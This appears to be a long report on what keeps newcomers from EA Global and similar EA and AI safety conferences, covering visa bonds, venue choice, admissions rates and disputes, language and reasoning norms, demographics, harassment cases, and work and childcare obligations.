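Nationals of 50 countries must also pay a bond before they get the visa. Under the State Department's *Countries Subject to Visa Bonds* (2026), applicants whom the consular officer finds otherwise eligible pay $10,000, $15,000 or $20,000, which the government returns if they keep to the visa's terms. The list includes Ethiopia, Nigeria and Bangladesh, but not Kenya or India. Paying the bond doesn't exempt anyone from the travel ban, according to Mondaq's *US Department of State Expands List of Countries Subject to Visa Bonds*.

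Someone else may pay the bond, so CEA could in principle pay it for its guests. Ten guests would tie up at least $100,000, and CEA could lose a deposit if a guest broke the terms. Most applicants have no such sponsor. Lee (2026) reports in *US to make visa bond requirements permanent, affecting mostly African countries* that the requirement covered roughly 20,000 applicants in its first year and that nearly half of them chose not to pay. US visitor visas issued to citizens of the listed countries fell by 83%. Some of these countries are also under the travel ban, so the bond probably didn't cause the whole fall.

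Academic conferences give some idea of the effect on attendance. The Academy of Management's annual meeting for business scholars, which draws up to 14,000 people, was held in Philadelphia in 2026. Early registrations pointed to about half the usual turnout, according to Times Higher Education's *European academics shun US business conference over Trump fears* (2026). The Academy then moved its 2027 meeting from Seattle to Vienna and plans to hold the following three in Toronto, Frankfurt and London. In March 2026, more than 2,000 mathematicians signed a letter against holding that year's International Congress of Mathematicians in the US, according to *U.S. Visa Vetting Policy Threatens Academic Exchanges* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

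Some people in these cases couldn't come, while others chose not to. Several of the Europeans who spoke to Times Higher Education could probably have entered the US, but objected to its policies or didn't want officials to look through their social media. The effect varies a lot between meetings. Physics Today reported in 2025 that some had lost roughly 20–30% of their attendance, while attendance at others, including a large physics meeting in California, had held up well.

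No published figures show how US entry policy has affected attendance at EA or AI safety events. Total attendance wouldn't show this, because a conference can grow while fewer people come from Lagos or Dhaka. CEA already asks on its application form whether people need a visa, so it could count how many of those who do are admitted but don't attend.

### Should EAG move somewhere cheaper?

When CEA announced its spending cuts after the collapse of FTX, a commenter who lived in London suggested holding some EAGs in countries with lower costs and easier visas, and spending the savings on people who couldn't otherwise afford to come. The commenter doubted that someone from England would mind much whether the conference was in London or in Porto, Riga or Prague, or that someone from Utah would prefer San Francisco to Mexico City. Another commenter expected an EAG in Mexico or India to attract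 many qualified people who weren't already attending.

Others replied that most EAG attendees live in the US and the UK, so attendees as a group would spend more money and time on travel after a move. One asked what share of attendees at the San Francisco and London conferences were local, which affects whether a move would save money overall. In a hypothetical case, a move saves $400 per attendee on the venue and food, and 60% of attendees would otherwise have come from nearby. If each of those attendees spends an extra $500 on flights and a hotel, that averages $300 across all attendees, and the move saves money overall. If they each spend an extra $800, the average is $480 and the move loses money. CEA has since more than halved the London conference's venue and catering bill without leaving the city, so a move would now save less than it would have in 2022.

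Supporters of a Mexico City event answered the point about who attends by noting that visas keep some people from reaching the US or the UK. Attendees are therefore more likely to be British or American than the people who would like to attend, so CEA can't use its current attendance lists to predict who would come to Mexico City.

A more serious objection is that the most engaged and influential people might not attend an EAG in India. In a separate exchange in 2023, another forum user argued that EAGs attract these people partly because the events take place where they live. Many of them would have to fly to India from the US, the UK and Europe. If they skipped it, Indian newcomers would have an easier trip but would mostly meet each other, which they can already do at a regional EAGx. The user concluded that CEA should keep EAG where it is and bring in people from the rest of the world.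 That was a reasonable plan in 2023, but it can't work for people who can't get a US visa.

CEA's published reasons for choosing a city don't mention entry rules. *Announcing EA Global* (2025) attributes the choice of New York to its large EA community, its successful EAGx in 2023, and its finance, media and philanthropy sectors. By contrast, *Visa*, from the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), an internet rights network, treats visa requirements as one of the basic criteria for choosing a host country.

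If all three EAGs moved away from the hubs, newcomers would probably lose more in contacts than they gained in access. The case for moving one is much better. San Francisco and London have the largest concentrations of people, but CEA already rotates its third conference between cities on the US East Coast. Toronto is a short flight from New York and would be open to some people whom the US currently bars. It wouldn't be especially cheap, and Canada also requires visas from Nigerians and Indians and refuses many of their applications. CEA would first need to find out which of the people it admits to the conference could enter Canada.

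## Who is admitted to conferences

The Centre for Effective Altruism approved about 84% of applications to EA Global in 2024, a higher share than many people in the movement had assumed. First-time applicants are probably accepted less often, and some people who would be accepted never apply.

### What the application asks

The Centre for Effective Altruism describes the EA Global (EAG) application form as "a short application about your work or plans", and one commenter on the EA Forum counted three short questions. Each application gets one reader from the admissions team, and borderline ones get one or two more. Readers may look up applicants online and sometimes contact references.

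In its post on the admissions bar, the Centre for Effective Altruism names two main criteria. The first is "EA context", meaning how well the applicant understands the movement's core ideas. Years of involvement don't count in themselves, but courses and reading groups help show understanding. The second is whether the applicant is in a position to advance in a career that fits EA principles, or to help others do so.

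In the post's examples, CEA would generally accept someone finishing a PhD in molecular biology who can't yet choose between alternative proteins and biosecurity but explains the choice clearly. It might reject someone who only writes "I plan to start an AI safety organisation", with no details or relevant experience. It might also reject someone who mainly wants to meet like-minded people, because it regards EAG as a professional event.

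Applicants can disagree with prevailing EA views if they explain why. Someone who works on an unusual cause can say that most people in EA don't prioritise it and give reasons for thinking they are wrong. Another applicant with the same job and plans who simply calls the cause "obviously in line with EA principles" looks as if they have misunderstood the ideas. CEA would say it selects for understanding, and that's partly right, but the first applicant may also just know what reviewers want to see explained, which is easier to learn for people who already have friends in the movement.

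Since 2024, CEA has put less weight on EA context for people with a lot of work experience. Someone new to EA with 15 years in non-profit governance, for example, might now get in. This helps mid-career newcomers but not students.

CEA also invites some people directly, mostly because they work at relevant organisations. A recommendation from a local group leader helps an applicant but does not guarantee a place. Offering to volunteer does not affect the admission decision.

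The Centre for Effective Altruism gives applicants inconsistent advice on how much to write. It tells them in its FAQ to "err on the side of writing more", but asks them in its admissions post to be concise. One person who had attended several times reported spending three hours or more on a new application, while another was shocked that anyone spent more than an hour. The form saves answers from previous years, but first-time applicants have none to reuse.

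The standard for EAGx is lower, and it is much easier for newcomers to tell whether they meet it. Applicants should have finished an introductory EA programme or read to a similar depth, want to know what to do with the ideas, and live in or come from the region. CEA encourages everyone who meets this standard to apply. The local organisers decide whom to admit, and they may steer someone from the UK who applies to EAGxBoston towards EAGxOxford.

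### Approval rates

The approval rates and applicant numbers below come from CEA's admissions post. The last column is calculated from them.

| Year | EAG conferences | Applicants | Approved | Turned away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Bay Area, London | 1,414 | 68% | about 460 |
| 2021 | London | 1,768 | 92% | about 140 |
| 2022 | Washington DC, San Francisco, London | 5,988 | 76% | about 1,440 |
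| 2023 | Bay Area, London, Boston | 4,036 | 76% | about 960 |
| 2024 | Bay Area, London, Boston | 3,460 | 84% | about 540 |

The 2021 rate is unusually high because CEA also invited people to attend virtually.

CEA approved about 150 fewer people in 2024 than in 2023, even though the approval rate rose. Applications fell by 576 and rejections by about 420. CEA suspects its change for experienced professionals had some effect on the rate. Weaker applicants may also have stopped applying, which would raise the rate even if admission standards stayed the same.

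The rates for undergraduates are lower. A student-group organiser who had badly misjudged the EAG figures got them from CEA's events team. The EAGx figures come from a forum reply whose author hadn't checked the data closely.

| Applicants | EAG | EAGx, 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All undergraduates | about 75% (2024) | about 82% |
| First-time undergraduates | about 50% (Bay Area 2025) | about 76% |

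The gap between first-timers and other undergraduates is much larger at EAG than at EAGx, although the two EAG figures come from different years and one covers a single conference. An undergraduate who has never been to either is usually better off starting with an EAGx, if one is within reach.

The overall approval rate can be high even when the rate for newcomers is much lower, because returning attendees raise the average. For example, if 600 of 1,000 applicants had attended before, and CEA approved 95% of them but only 68% of the 400 newcomers, the overall rate would be 84%. These numbers are invented because CEA's post doesn't separate first-time applicants from the rest.

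Many first-time undergraduate applicants may have done little with EA ideas so far, so their low admission rate could reflect deliberate selection rather than a barrier. The admissions process is a barrier for good applicants whom reviewers misjudge and for good candidates who don't apply.

Not everyone who gets in can come, either. In 2024, 216 people cancelled because they couldn't afford to attend, about 30% of all cancellations.

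### People who never apply

The Centre for Effective Altruism suspects that applications have fallen partly because people who would meet the admissions bar overestimate it. It also cites less travel support, limited marketing and wider trends in community building, but nobody knows how large each effect is.

One commenter under Scott Alexander's *Open EA Global* (2022) had not applied to EA Global for several years. They had led a discussion group there in 2018, had recently won a second prize in the EA Forum's writing contest, and were researching ways to prevent miscarriages. They assumed that everyone admitted worked in EA, had done a formal fellowship or was well known. Another commenter replied that most attendees from their own country fit none of these descriptions.

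Others stay away because they don't want to take someone else's place. Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, was one of them. He tires quickly at conferences and doubted that anything he heard at EAG would change his career, so he didn't want to displace a student who had dreamed of going. When he mentioned this in a group of five, two of the others said they had stopped applying for similar reasons. He thought there could be hundreds of such people, though a few friends are a poor sample.

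Nathan, who led EAG at the time, replied that CEA accepts everyone above a fixed bar, so nobody takes anyone else's place. But people had good reason to think otherwise. In an acceptance email, CEA had asked people who couldn't come to say so, "so that we can give your spot to another applicant", and its admissions FAQ listed limited space as the most common reason for rejection. Nathan called these messages out of date and corrected them.

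Places at an EAGx can be limited. *Proposed improvements to EAG(x) admissions process* (2023) includes a sample email that asks accepted attendees to confirm, because more than 100 people are on the waiting list. Someone who gives up a place when there is a waiting list may be helping another applicant.

### The case for an open conference

Alexander proposed opening EAG to anyone who wants to attend. About 1,500 people had come to the most recent one, compared with 10,000 at the American Psychiatric Association's conference and 13,000 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. He concluded that EAG was small by choice.

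He argues that rejection hurts people and can drive them out of the movement. He described a volunteer who had helped for several years before the organisers decided the volunteer wasn't impressive enough to attend. When something later went wrong and the organisers asked for help, the volunteer took obvious pleasure in refusing.

In the comments, Alexander used made-up numbers to illustrate how many people EA might lose through rejections. If CEA rejects 1,000 people a year, 5% might leave EA out of anger or discouragement, and another 5% might leave because they missed an experience that would have kept them, for a total of 100 people. The same percentages give 54 people for the roughly 540 rejections in 2024. Nathan said an internal CEA report had found a real but fairly small discouraging effect on rejected applicants, and that CEA worried more about people who never apply.

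Alexander also argued that reviewers can't reliably tell who is promising. In his early twenties he was teaching English for $20,000 a year at a Japanese company that soon went bankrupt. The journalist Kelsey Piper, at a similar age, was on leave from college and babysitting in exchange for room and board. Years later, ambitious students asked them both for career advice.

He added that organisers will admit the applicants who best match their current idea of promise, whereas EA is supposed to look for causes it has missed. The conversation he remembered best from EAG 2017 was with a working-class recovering alcoholic who campaigned against social pressure to drink. Two comments under *Open EA Global* support the worry about judging people by their applications. CEA rejected one applicant, then accepted them once they could list an internship at an EA organisation, although they felt they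 hadn't changed. A startup founder with about $1 million in EA-related funding was also admitted only after updating their application.

CEA responds that an imperfect process can still provide some useful information. The internship example is also a weaker criticism of the process than it seems, because the internship gave the applicant more to discuss with other attendees.

Finally, Alexander said that people go to conferences to learn, see friends or rediscover their enthusiasm, as well as to network. He suggested opening the talks to everyone and restricting only the networking app, or holding separate selective conferences on AI and global health. Nathan thought that restricting the app would make some attendees feel like second-class citizens and wouldn't protect the many conversations that start by chance.

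When the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) published its 84% acceptance rate, Alexander asked why it didn't admit everyone except extreme misfits. If nothing else changed, about one attendee in six would be someone CEA would have rejected. CEA replied that an open conference would also attract many more applicants below the admission bar, and perhaps not enough of the people the bar puts off. If chance conversations got worse, senior people might stop coming, which would make the conference less useful to everyone else.

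There is some support for this. One commenter, who had written up grant decisions for an EA fund, said they would probably stop attending EAG if admission were open. Another attendee said that selective admission made them more willing to meet strangers, which is what newcomers need. When CEA asked attendees at San Francisco in 2022 about the conference's size, 53% wanted it to stay the same, 34% wanted more attendees and 14% wanted fewer. As Nathan acknowledged, all of these people had already been admitted.

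### Constance Li's three rejections

One of the comments Alexander quoted came from Constance Li, a physician who later identified herself and published her correspondence with CEA. Li joined the movement in 2010 and ran a successful campaign for cage-free eggs at Rutgers University. She chose medicine because EA advice at the time favoured high-paid careers that let people donate more.

Li first applied to EAG London in late 2021. She had never heard of a conference that required an application, so she treated the form as a formality, and CEA turned her down. In April 2022 she applied to the Washington DC conference and heard nothing for four months. During that time, a CEA staff member saw that she was unhappy and spoke to her for over an hour. Li then started going to EA events in New York.

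CEA rejected Li a second time a few days after the call. She spent two hours on a third application, which described her medical practice, her plans to fund animal welfare projects and her links to well-known people in EA. A well-connected friend recommended her. CEA rejected her again in September and declined to give feedback. Without an explanation, Li feared that EA no longer cared about animals, although CEA says it doesn't favour any cause in admissions.

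The staff member replied publicly that she had explained the first rejection during the call and had suggested an EAGx instead. She didn't think Li's post reflected what she had said, but wouldn't discuss the application in public. Li acknowledged that people who read her draft had spotted possible red flags in the application. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the decision was wrong, but the account shows how frustrating the process can be for someone who has spent years acting on EA ideas.

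Li proposed several changes:

- Sort rejections by reason and send template emails that point to a suitable next step, such as a course or local group.
- Survey rejected applicants about how the decision affected them and their plans.
- Publish rejection rates and the internal report on the cost of rejection.
- Let outsiders audit a random sample of decisions.
- Train staff to write to rejected applicants more considerately.
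- Give the conference a name that sounds less like a gathering of the whole movement.

The survey is probably the most useful of these. Using repeat applications to measure discouragement would count Li herself as not discouraged. She reasonably objects that the form makes it easy to reapply and that someone can do so while becoming steadily more disillusioned.

CEA has since published approval rates and examples of its reasoning. It still generally doesn't explain individual decisions, though it invites rejected applicants to email questions. The high approval rate may make rejection feel worse. One commenter called it "a real spit in the face" for people CEA had turned down.

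### CEA's defence of selection

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) says its programmes exist to improve the world, so a place at EA Global isn't a reward for commitment or past good work. It accepts that some dedicated people will be disappointed. CEA tells applicants that a rejection reflects their fit for one conference and is not a signal to employers or funders. The principle is sensible, but it's hard to see a rejection that way when the criteria include how well someone understands EA and whether they seem likely to do much good.

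CEA says it doesn't give more feedback because it receives thousands of applications, often has nothing constructive to suggest, and thinks detailed advice would help people write what reviewers want to hear. The number of applications is a weaker reason than it used to be. At ten minutes each, brief notes to everyone turned away would have taken about 240 hours in 2022 and 90 hours in 2024. The worry about gaming applies less to a template that says "finish an introductory course first", since applicants who follow this advice become a better fit.

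CEA also argues that EAG is a better fit for people facing particular decisions, such as which career to pursue, than for people who have an ordinary job and donate. Yet CEA now reports donations among its results. According to Zach and Oscar, 41 people at EAG New York in 2025 pledged to give 10% of their income and 37 made a trial pledge, together about 8% of attendees. These pledges weaken the case for treating donors as a poor fit, but they don't prove that EAG should admit more donors, since many of the people who pledged may have come for career reasons.

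CEA points rejected applicants to its other events. When it defended its admissions policy after these disputes, it said EAGx conferences served about twice as many people as EAGs, but in 2025 they served only about 10% more. However, CEA now has the Summits and a much larger virtual conference, whereas Nathan confirmed in 2022 that it had no conference with open admission. Newcomers rejected by EAG therefore have better alternatives than Li had, although many regions have no EAGx nearby.

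### Growth without a lower bar

Li and colleagues report that EAG attendance rose from 2,294 people in 2024 to 2,943 in 2025, and that CEA didn't change the admissions bar. They credit much of the increase to moving the East Coast conference from Boston to New York and sending more emails encouraging people to sign up.

If CEA is right about the bar, hundreds of additional people could meet it in 2025. This supports Alexander's claim that EAG was missing good attendees, but CEA reached some of them without admitting everyone. The figures don't show how many had previously expected to be rejected. Some may have found New York easier to reach, and others may not have known about the conference before. CEA is also judging its own standard, so approval rates for 2025, with first-time applicants listed separately, would make its statement easier to check.

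The growth also weakens one argument against a larger conference. *A reflection on EA Global London* reports that EAG London got its highest-ever recommendation score in 2025, even though attendance had grown by 12%. But the score comes only from people who were admitted, so CEA can't use it to predict how an open conference would go. CEA could learn more by admitting applicants by default at one of its three EAGs and comparing the meetings there with those at the other two.

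For now, CEA is trying to persuade more people to apply. Before the 2026 London conference, Solar wrote that the bar was "more accessible than people often assume" and that applications had already passed the previous year's total. Li and colleagues describe how CEA also encourages the groups it mentors to hold events where members apply to conferences together. A student in one of these groups can ask an experienced member to read a draft application, while someone with no group nearby has to work out what the reviewers want from CEA's website.

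## Language, social norms and belonging

A newcomer with a place, a ticket and a visa can still leave a conference with few useful contacts. Conversations are in English and favour people who argue in a particular way, and most attendees are usually male, white, fairly young and highly educated. Nobody turns newcomers away for being different, so these barriers can't be measured by a refusal rate. The evidence comes from attendance records, individual accounts, and surveys that mostly reach people who stayed.

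### English as the working language

EA Global and many AI safety workshops run in English, usually without interpreters, which means extra work for anyone who learned English as a second language. Utrecht University's *Non-native English speakers face significant disadvantages in the humanities* describes a survey of 1,615 philosophers from 68 countries. Whatever their level of English, non-native speakers needed considerably longer to read and to prepare talks, had more English manuscripts rejected, and felt more anxious about contributing to workshops. The researchers warn in a guest post, Daily Nous' *The Hidden Costs of Being a Non-Native English Speaker in Philosophy* (2025), that insights and objections may go unspoken. Many native speakers reported difficulties too, so language probably doesn't explain all the anxiety.

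One-on-one meetings leave little time for language difficulties. Someone who needs a fifth more time to say the same things can say in 25 minutes only what others would say in about 21, and may not want to spend any of that time asking the other person to repeat a sentence.

Listeners can also mistake fluency for ability. Gogloza (2019) argues in *English as a dominant language in the movement* that people automatically judge fluent speakers to be more competent, and that fluent speakers tend to see themselves that way too. This could affect grants, because funders assess an organisation's managers as well as its plans. Some support comes from outside EA, where studies cited in the Association for Psychological Science's *Can Having a Foreign Accent Hurt Your Career?* show that companies generally pass over non-native speakers for top management jobs.

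A co-director of EA Switzerland, originally from France, raised the problem of language barriers at EAG Boston in 2023 and later on the EA Forum. The co-director was scared to bring it up in front of a mostly native-speaking audience, and wrote that people avoid asking others to slow down because it can make them look incompetent. Someone had also told the co-director that a Swiss project was hard to assess because they had less sense of how selective it was than they did for American projects. Better English wouldn't fix that, because the assessor knew less about Switzerland.

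One reader replied that most professional EA roles depend heavily on communicating in English, so it isn't a problem if people who grew up practising it hold more of the jobs, just as tall people hold more places in basketball teams. Another reader doubted that English mattered more in EA than in academia or start-ups, which they thought had a wider mix of native languages.

Some jobs, such as briefing British ministers, require excellent spoken English, and employers are right to test for it. But an accent doesn't make an experiment or a budget any worse. Employers and funders could reduce the influence of accents on their decisions by judging written work before they meet an applicant. AI tools have made good written English much easier to produce, but they help less in informal conversation.

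### An expected style of reasoning

People in EA and AI safety generally expect each other to say how confident they are, spell out their assumptions, and separate what they know from what they are guessing. A student who has picked up these habits might write, "I'm about 70% confident that companies would obey this law, mainly because two of them already do what it requires, but I haven't looked at smaller firms." A civil servant with twenty years' experience of regulation might write, "Companies will comply." The civil servant probably knows far more, but a reviewer who sees no reasons may conclude that the civil servant has none.

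Specialist vocabulary makes conversations harder for newcomers to follow. "Updating" means changing one's mind in response to evidence, "x-risk" is short for existential risk, and a "crux" is a point that would change someone's conclusion if they were wrong about it. These ideas aren't difficult, but a newcomer who hears several such terms in one conversation has to keep interrupting or pretend to understand.

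An editor who moved into AI safety after fifteen years in Russian-language media describes the same problem. In some intellectual traditions, writers show authority by drawing their material together into a firm conclusion, with little visible hedging. The editor thinks that people in EA and AI safety may mistake this difference in style for weaker reasoning, but acknowledges that this is one person's experience.

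An exchange on the EA Forum in November 2025 shows how quickly a newcomer can break these norms. Someone who had discovered EA that March asked about its lack of diversity and claimed, without giving evidence, that white, male, tech-focused people had "historically been disconnected from social impact". The post's first votes were negative. One experienced member thought the newcomer should have asked an AI system first, and wrote that the remark made them "much less inclined to want this person to stick around". Others objected that such a remark would be accepted in many communities, and that a newcomer couldn't be expected to know that EA was different. Several people welcomed the newcomer and answered the question, and the post's score later became positive.

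The remark was a sweeping claim about a very large group of people, so it was reasonable to ask for evidence, but much less reasonable to decide from that one sentence whether its author should stay.

The norms are useful because much of the work in EA and AI safety concerns questions nobody can settle for years, such as whether a training method will keep a future AI system safe. If a researcher states their assumptions, a stranger can find the weak one without trusting the researcher's credentials. This should help newcomers, who often have no credentials. In *Why do EA events attract more men than women?* (Kirsten, 2019), one regular attendee remembered being nervous because people sounded quite confident about things they had "kind of read about". It would have helped if those people had stated their uncertainty more openly.

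One argument for changing the norms for expressing uncertainty is that reviewers may end up scoring style instead of reasoning. A civil servant who could explain very well how sure they are, and why, might never be asked. Someone who has learned to attach a percentage to every claim can seem careful even if they aren't.

Nobody seems to have measured how large this penalty is. A fellowship could measure it fairly easily by having reviewers score the same application written in two styles. In the meantime, organisers can keep asking for reasons and confidence levels, but they should state on the form that they want these, give an example, and ask a follow-up question before marking someone down. Jargon is easier to give up, at least with newcomers, because a plain phrase usually conveys the same meaning.

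### Being one of few people in the room

A Hispanic attendee at an EA Global conference overheard a woman tell a friend about a workshop's "20:3" ratio, apparently of men to women. The attendee then realised they had been the only Hispanic person at every session they attended until their second-to-last.

*Racial and gender demographics at EA Global in 2022* (Labenz, Li and Nathan, 2023) reports that about 5% of registered attendees that year were Hispanic and 2% were Black. At those rates, a Hispanic person in a room with 20 other randomly chosen attendees would have about a 36% chance of being the only Hispanic person there, and a Black person would have about a 67% chance of being the only Black person.

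A CEA staff member interviewed women who knew four EA organisations with unusually homogeneous staff. The women felt that speaking up was riskier when there were few people like them, because their mistakes might reflect on their whole group. They also found it discouraging to be mistaken for visitors or operations staff. The interviews were about workplaces, but a newcomer could easily have the same experiences at a conference.

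### Who came back in London

The best evidence on whether people return comes from EA London's attendance records from June 2016 to March 2018. David Nash, who helped run the group, compiled the records, and Kirsten (2018) published the results in *Are men more likely to attend EA London events?* Software guessed each person's gender from their name, and Nash corrected some entries by hand. Random errors in recorded gender would mostly hide a difference between men and women rather than create one.

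The records cover 681 men and 601 women. Similar numbers came only once (473 men and 481 women), but 31% of the men came back, compared with 20% of the women, and 14% of the men attended at least four events, compared with 6% of the women. Women made up 49% of attendance at talks, reading groups and other non-social events, but 35% at socials. Kirsten reports that strategy meetings were also much more male, but gives no figures.

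The records don't support the idea that women stayed away because their first event was mostly men. Women who never returned had been to a first event where 49% of attendees were female on average, compared with 45% for women who did return. Pubs don't seem to be the main cause either. An organiser in Cambridge knew at least two committed women who felt uncomfortable at pub socials, but EA London saw similar gender ratios at picnics, hikes and Disney films.

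One reader concluded that EA London should try to attract more men, since each man who tried an event was likely to attend more. A reply pointed out that unbalanced events could put off very capable women for years. Kirsten concluded, more usefully, that EA London didn't need to advertise differently to women, who were already coming, but did need to find out why they left.

Kirsten then held two focus groups in summer 2018, one with four men and one with three women, including Kirsten. Both groups enjoyed the ideas and the company but complained about lack of time and feeling ill-informed. One participant thought most people in EA had PhDs. The women emphasized time more. They were uncomfortable with anti-feminist views and recalled clumsy advances and repeated messages, but said none of this had much effect on their attendance.

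These results provide little evidence about the women who left, because Kirsten chose the people with the highest attendance, who might have had better experiences than most or been less bothered by bad ones. Kirsten recommended interviewing women who had stopped coming.

### How large the differences are in surveys

Differences between men and others are much smaller in surveys than in the London records. The welcome ratings in the first row below come from EA Global feedback forms, and the other two rows from the 2024 EA Survey. "Others" means women and non-binary attendees in the first row, and everyone who didn't identify as a man in the other two.

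| Question | Men | Others | Gap | Gap as share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt welcome at EAG, 2022 (1–5) | 4.56 | 4.46 | 0.10 | 2.5% |
| Satisfaction with the EA community, 2024 (1–10) | 7.24 | 6.88 | 0.37 | 4% |
| Likelihood of still being involved in three years, 2024 (1–7) | 5.58 | 5.41 | 0.17 | 3% |

All three gender gaps are statistically significant but small. The gap in intention to stay has changed little since *EA Survey 2022*, when it was 0.22 points. Scores differ more by engagement than by gender. In 2024, highly engaged respondents scored 0.50 points higher on satisfaction and 0.44 points higher on intention to stay than less engaged respondents. White and non-white respondents gave almost the same answers to both questions.

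CEA doesn't currently consider the welcome gap a major problem, which is a fair reading of the ratings. But Labenz and colleagues note that people who feel less welcome may not come back and so be missing from the data. For example, a survey of everyone who had been to at least four EA London events would have reached only 37 of the 601 women who ever came, and those 37 might well have been nearly as happy as the men.

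The ratings by race could also hide differences among people of colour. CEA found no significant difference between people of colour and other attendees, but about three-quarters of the people of colour at its 2022 conferences were Asian. Asian attendees' ratings would largely determine the average even if Black attendees felt much less welcome. Several readers asked for a finer breakdown, and Angelina Li explained that the groups were small and that assistants had sorted free-text answers by hand.

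CEA's post doesn't report ratings by age, although one reader asked whether people over 40 felt as welcome as people under 30. In the 2024 EA Survey, older respondents were somewhat less satisfied with the community after adjusting for other factors.

A high score can also reflect low expectations. One commenter gave an EAG the top mark because nobody was mean to them. They then went to a blockchain conference, where strangers invited them to their tables and drew them into conversations. If they had gone to that conference first, they would have given the EAG about three out of five.

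People bring up diversity more often when asked directly what makes them dissatisfied. In *Updates on community health survey results*, Moss, Elsey and Sleegers surveyed 398 people in December 2023 and January 2024, and 304 of them gave reasons for dissatisfaction. Of those, 38% mentioned diversity and inclusion, more than any other topic, and 19% called it a very important reason. The category covers sexism, racism, and too much focus on young people or on the US and UK. It also includes the roughly 2% of answers that complained of too much attention to such issues.

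### Sexual misconduct and whether women stay

In February 2023, TIME magazine published women's accounts of sexual harassment and abuse in effective altruism. One woman described an influential man whose role included steering promising students towards sought-after jobs. She said he had her flown to the UK for a job interview, expected her to stay at his home, and made a sexual remark when she arrived. He was on the board of CEA's parent charity when the article appeared, and then resigned. CEA's community liaison had received a report in 2021 about the incident, but told the full boards only after the article appeared. A later review found that the community health team had put too little effort into following up reports about him.

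Newcomers are especially vulnerable in this situation. Someone with many contacts can avoid one powerful person, but a newcomer with only one contact may lose access to the field by complaining, so leaving quietly may seem easier.

CEA had already begun to look into the wider problem in December 2022, when it started a project on the experiences of women and of non-binary and trans people (Catherine, *Plans for investigating and improving the experience of women*). The team interviewed about 40 people and shared its findings with EA organisations, but hadn't published them by March 2025. At CEA's request, Moss also launched a survey on harassment (2023, *Announcing Surveys on Community Health, Causes, and Harassment*). In the separate survey about dissatisfaction, only 3% of those who gave reasons named harassment scandals as a very important one, but people who had left because of harassment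 were unlikely to be in that sample.

In *CEA's response to sexual harassment*, Fran (2026) described why she resigned from the team that runs EA Global. A colleague had circulated a document that included a sexualised account of her rape, which was unrelated to work, and the senior staff who received it took no action to protect her for about nine months. An external investigator found that this was sexual harassment under UK law and that CEA hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it, though he saw no evidence that managers had knowingly allowed it. CEA's chief executive apologised publicly and said CEA had made serious mistakes.

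Fran also writes that many women in the community have told her about harassment they never reported to CEA's community health team. If so, the number of reports is a poor guide to how common harassment is. Her own case gives newcomers some reason to doubt that a complaint to CEA will lead to prompt action.

### Class and elite education

Class is less visible than gender or ethnicity, and none of the ratings above are broken down by it. EAG and EAGx conferences have held meetups for people from underrepresented groups since about 2018, and later added "socioeconomic diversity" meetups for people who grew up with little money or were the first in their family to go to university. One white, straight man who was the first in his family to attend college wrote that EA was the only place where he had ever counted as diverse.

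He also complained that career advice from 80,000 Hours was useless to the average person, because it assumed six or more years of university, while only about 12% of people go to graduate school. Some people in EA had told him that his after-school programme was a waste of time because it wasn't aimed at the highest achievers. Another commenter shared his frustration and said that career advice usually offered little to people who lacked mentors, credentials or savings, or who had a family to support.

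A commenter who disagreed checked the first article in the 80,000 Hours career guide and found that almost all of it applied to ordinary people. Its charts on income and satisfaction started at $10,000 a year, and nothing in it depended on a postgraduate degree. On the after-school programme, the commenter argued that EA exists to set priorities, so people can think a project does little good without wanting to exclude anyone. The original critic replied that the article was about making a difference in general, and that he was criticising the concrete career advice.

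The reply shows that some of the advice suits people without elite degrees, but the opening article of a career guide is likely to be its most general part. A better test would be to count how many of the specific careers 80,000 Hours recommends need a postgraduate degree or several months without pay.

Some of those careers, such as research on training AI systems safely, need long study for good reason. But the field also employs event organisers, accountants and office managers. A newcomer who hears mostly about research careers and meets mostly people with PhDs may never find out that these jobs exist.

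## Time, work and family obligations

Conferences and training programmes take time as well as money, and people with jobs, children or religious duties often can't choose when they are free. Most of the evidence here comes from organisers' published rules and individual accounts, because nobody seems to have counted the people who stay away for lack of time.

### Fitting in a conference weekend

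All three EA Global conferences in 2026 ran from Friday to Sunday. In London the Friday programme is usually just a reception. In 2025 the Centre for Effective Altruism let people arrive at any point in the weekend, and the talks and workshops ended at about 6pm on Sunday. A Londoner with an office job needs at most a day off, while someone flying in from Nairobi needs two or three. Weekend events suit office workers, but not nurses or shop staff who work on Saturdays, or parents whose children are out of school.

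The one-day Summits take much less time. The Centre for Effective Altruism listed eight for August to December 2026, seven on Saturdays and one on a Sunday.

People with obligations also need early notice of whether they have been accepted. One forum user pointed out that late decisions are especially stressful for parents, carers and disabled people. Solar listed 1 February as the application deadline for EAG San Francisco 2026, which began 12 days later. EAGxBerlin accepted applications until 1 November 2026 and aimed to answer within ten business days, so someone who applied on the last day could have heard back on the day the conference opened. Late deadlines help people whose plans change, but a parent who needs a babysitter for three days has to apply months earlier.

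The February and October EAGs fell during term at most US universities, and the late May EAG fell during exam season at many British ones. Some regional conferences fit students' schedules better. EAGxOxford, for example, took place in late September, about two weeks before Oxford's term began.

People who have to put a child to bed also miss conversations that happen in the evening. At EAG San Francisco in 2022, sessions ended at about 6pm on Saturday and Sunday, but the Centre for Effective Altruism served food and drink until 10pm and encouraged people to stay and socialise. Local groups also struggle to find a time that suits everyone, since people with ordinary jobs can rarely come during the day and many parents can't come in the evening.

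Online events remove the need to travel, but live sessions can still fall at inconvenient hours for people in other time zones. The Centre for Effective Altruism held its virtual conference, EA Connect, on 5–7 December 2025. At that time of year, a live session at 6pm in London starts at 10am in San Francisco, 11.30pm in Delhi and 2am the next day in Singapore. One-on-one meetings are easier to schedule because two people can choose a time that suits both. A mentor in San Francisco who is free at 5pm can talk to a student in Singapore at 9am the next day.

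### Who looks after the children

The Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA's) guide for the 2022 San Francisco conference listed a room where parents could feed or change a baby, but no childcare. CEA's current FAQ doesn't mention childcare either, though it invites people to ask about accessibility. Attendees must be at least 18. CEA used to admit younger people with a chaperone, but its insurance no longer allows this. The FAQ doesn't say whether the age limit applies to a baby in a sling, so parents would have to ask before booking.

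The Centre for Effective Altruism's travel support covers only transport and accommodation, and EAGxCDMX didn't list childcare among the costs it covered. A single parent whose flight is paid for could still be unable to attend.

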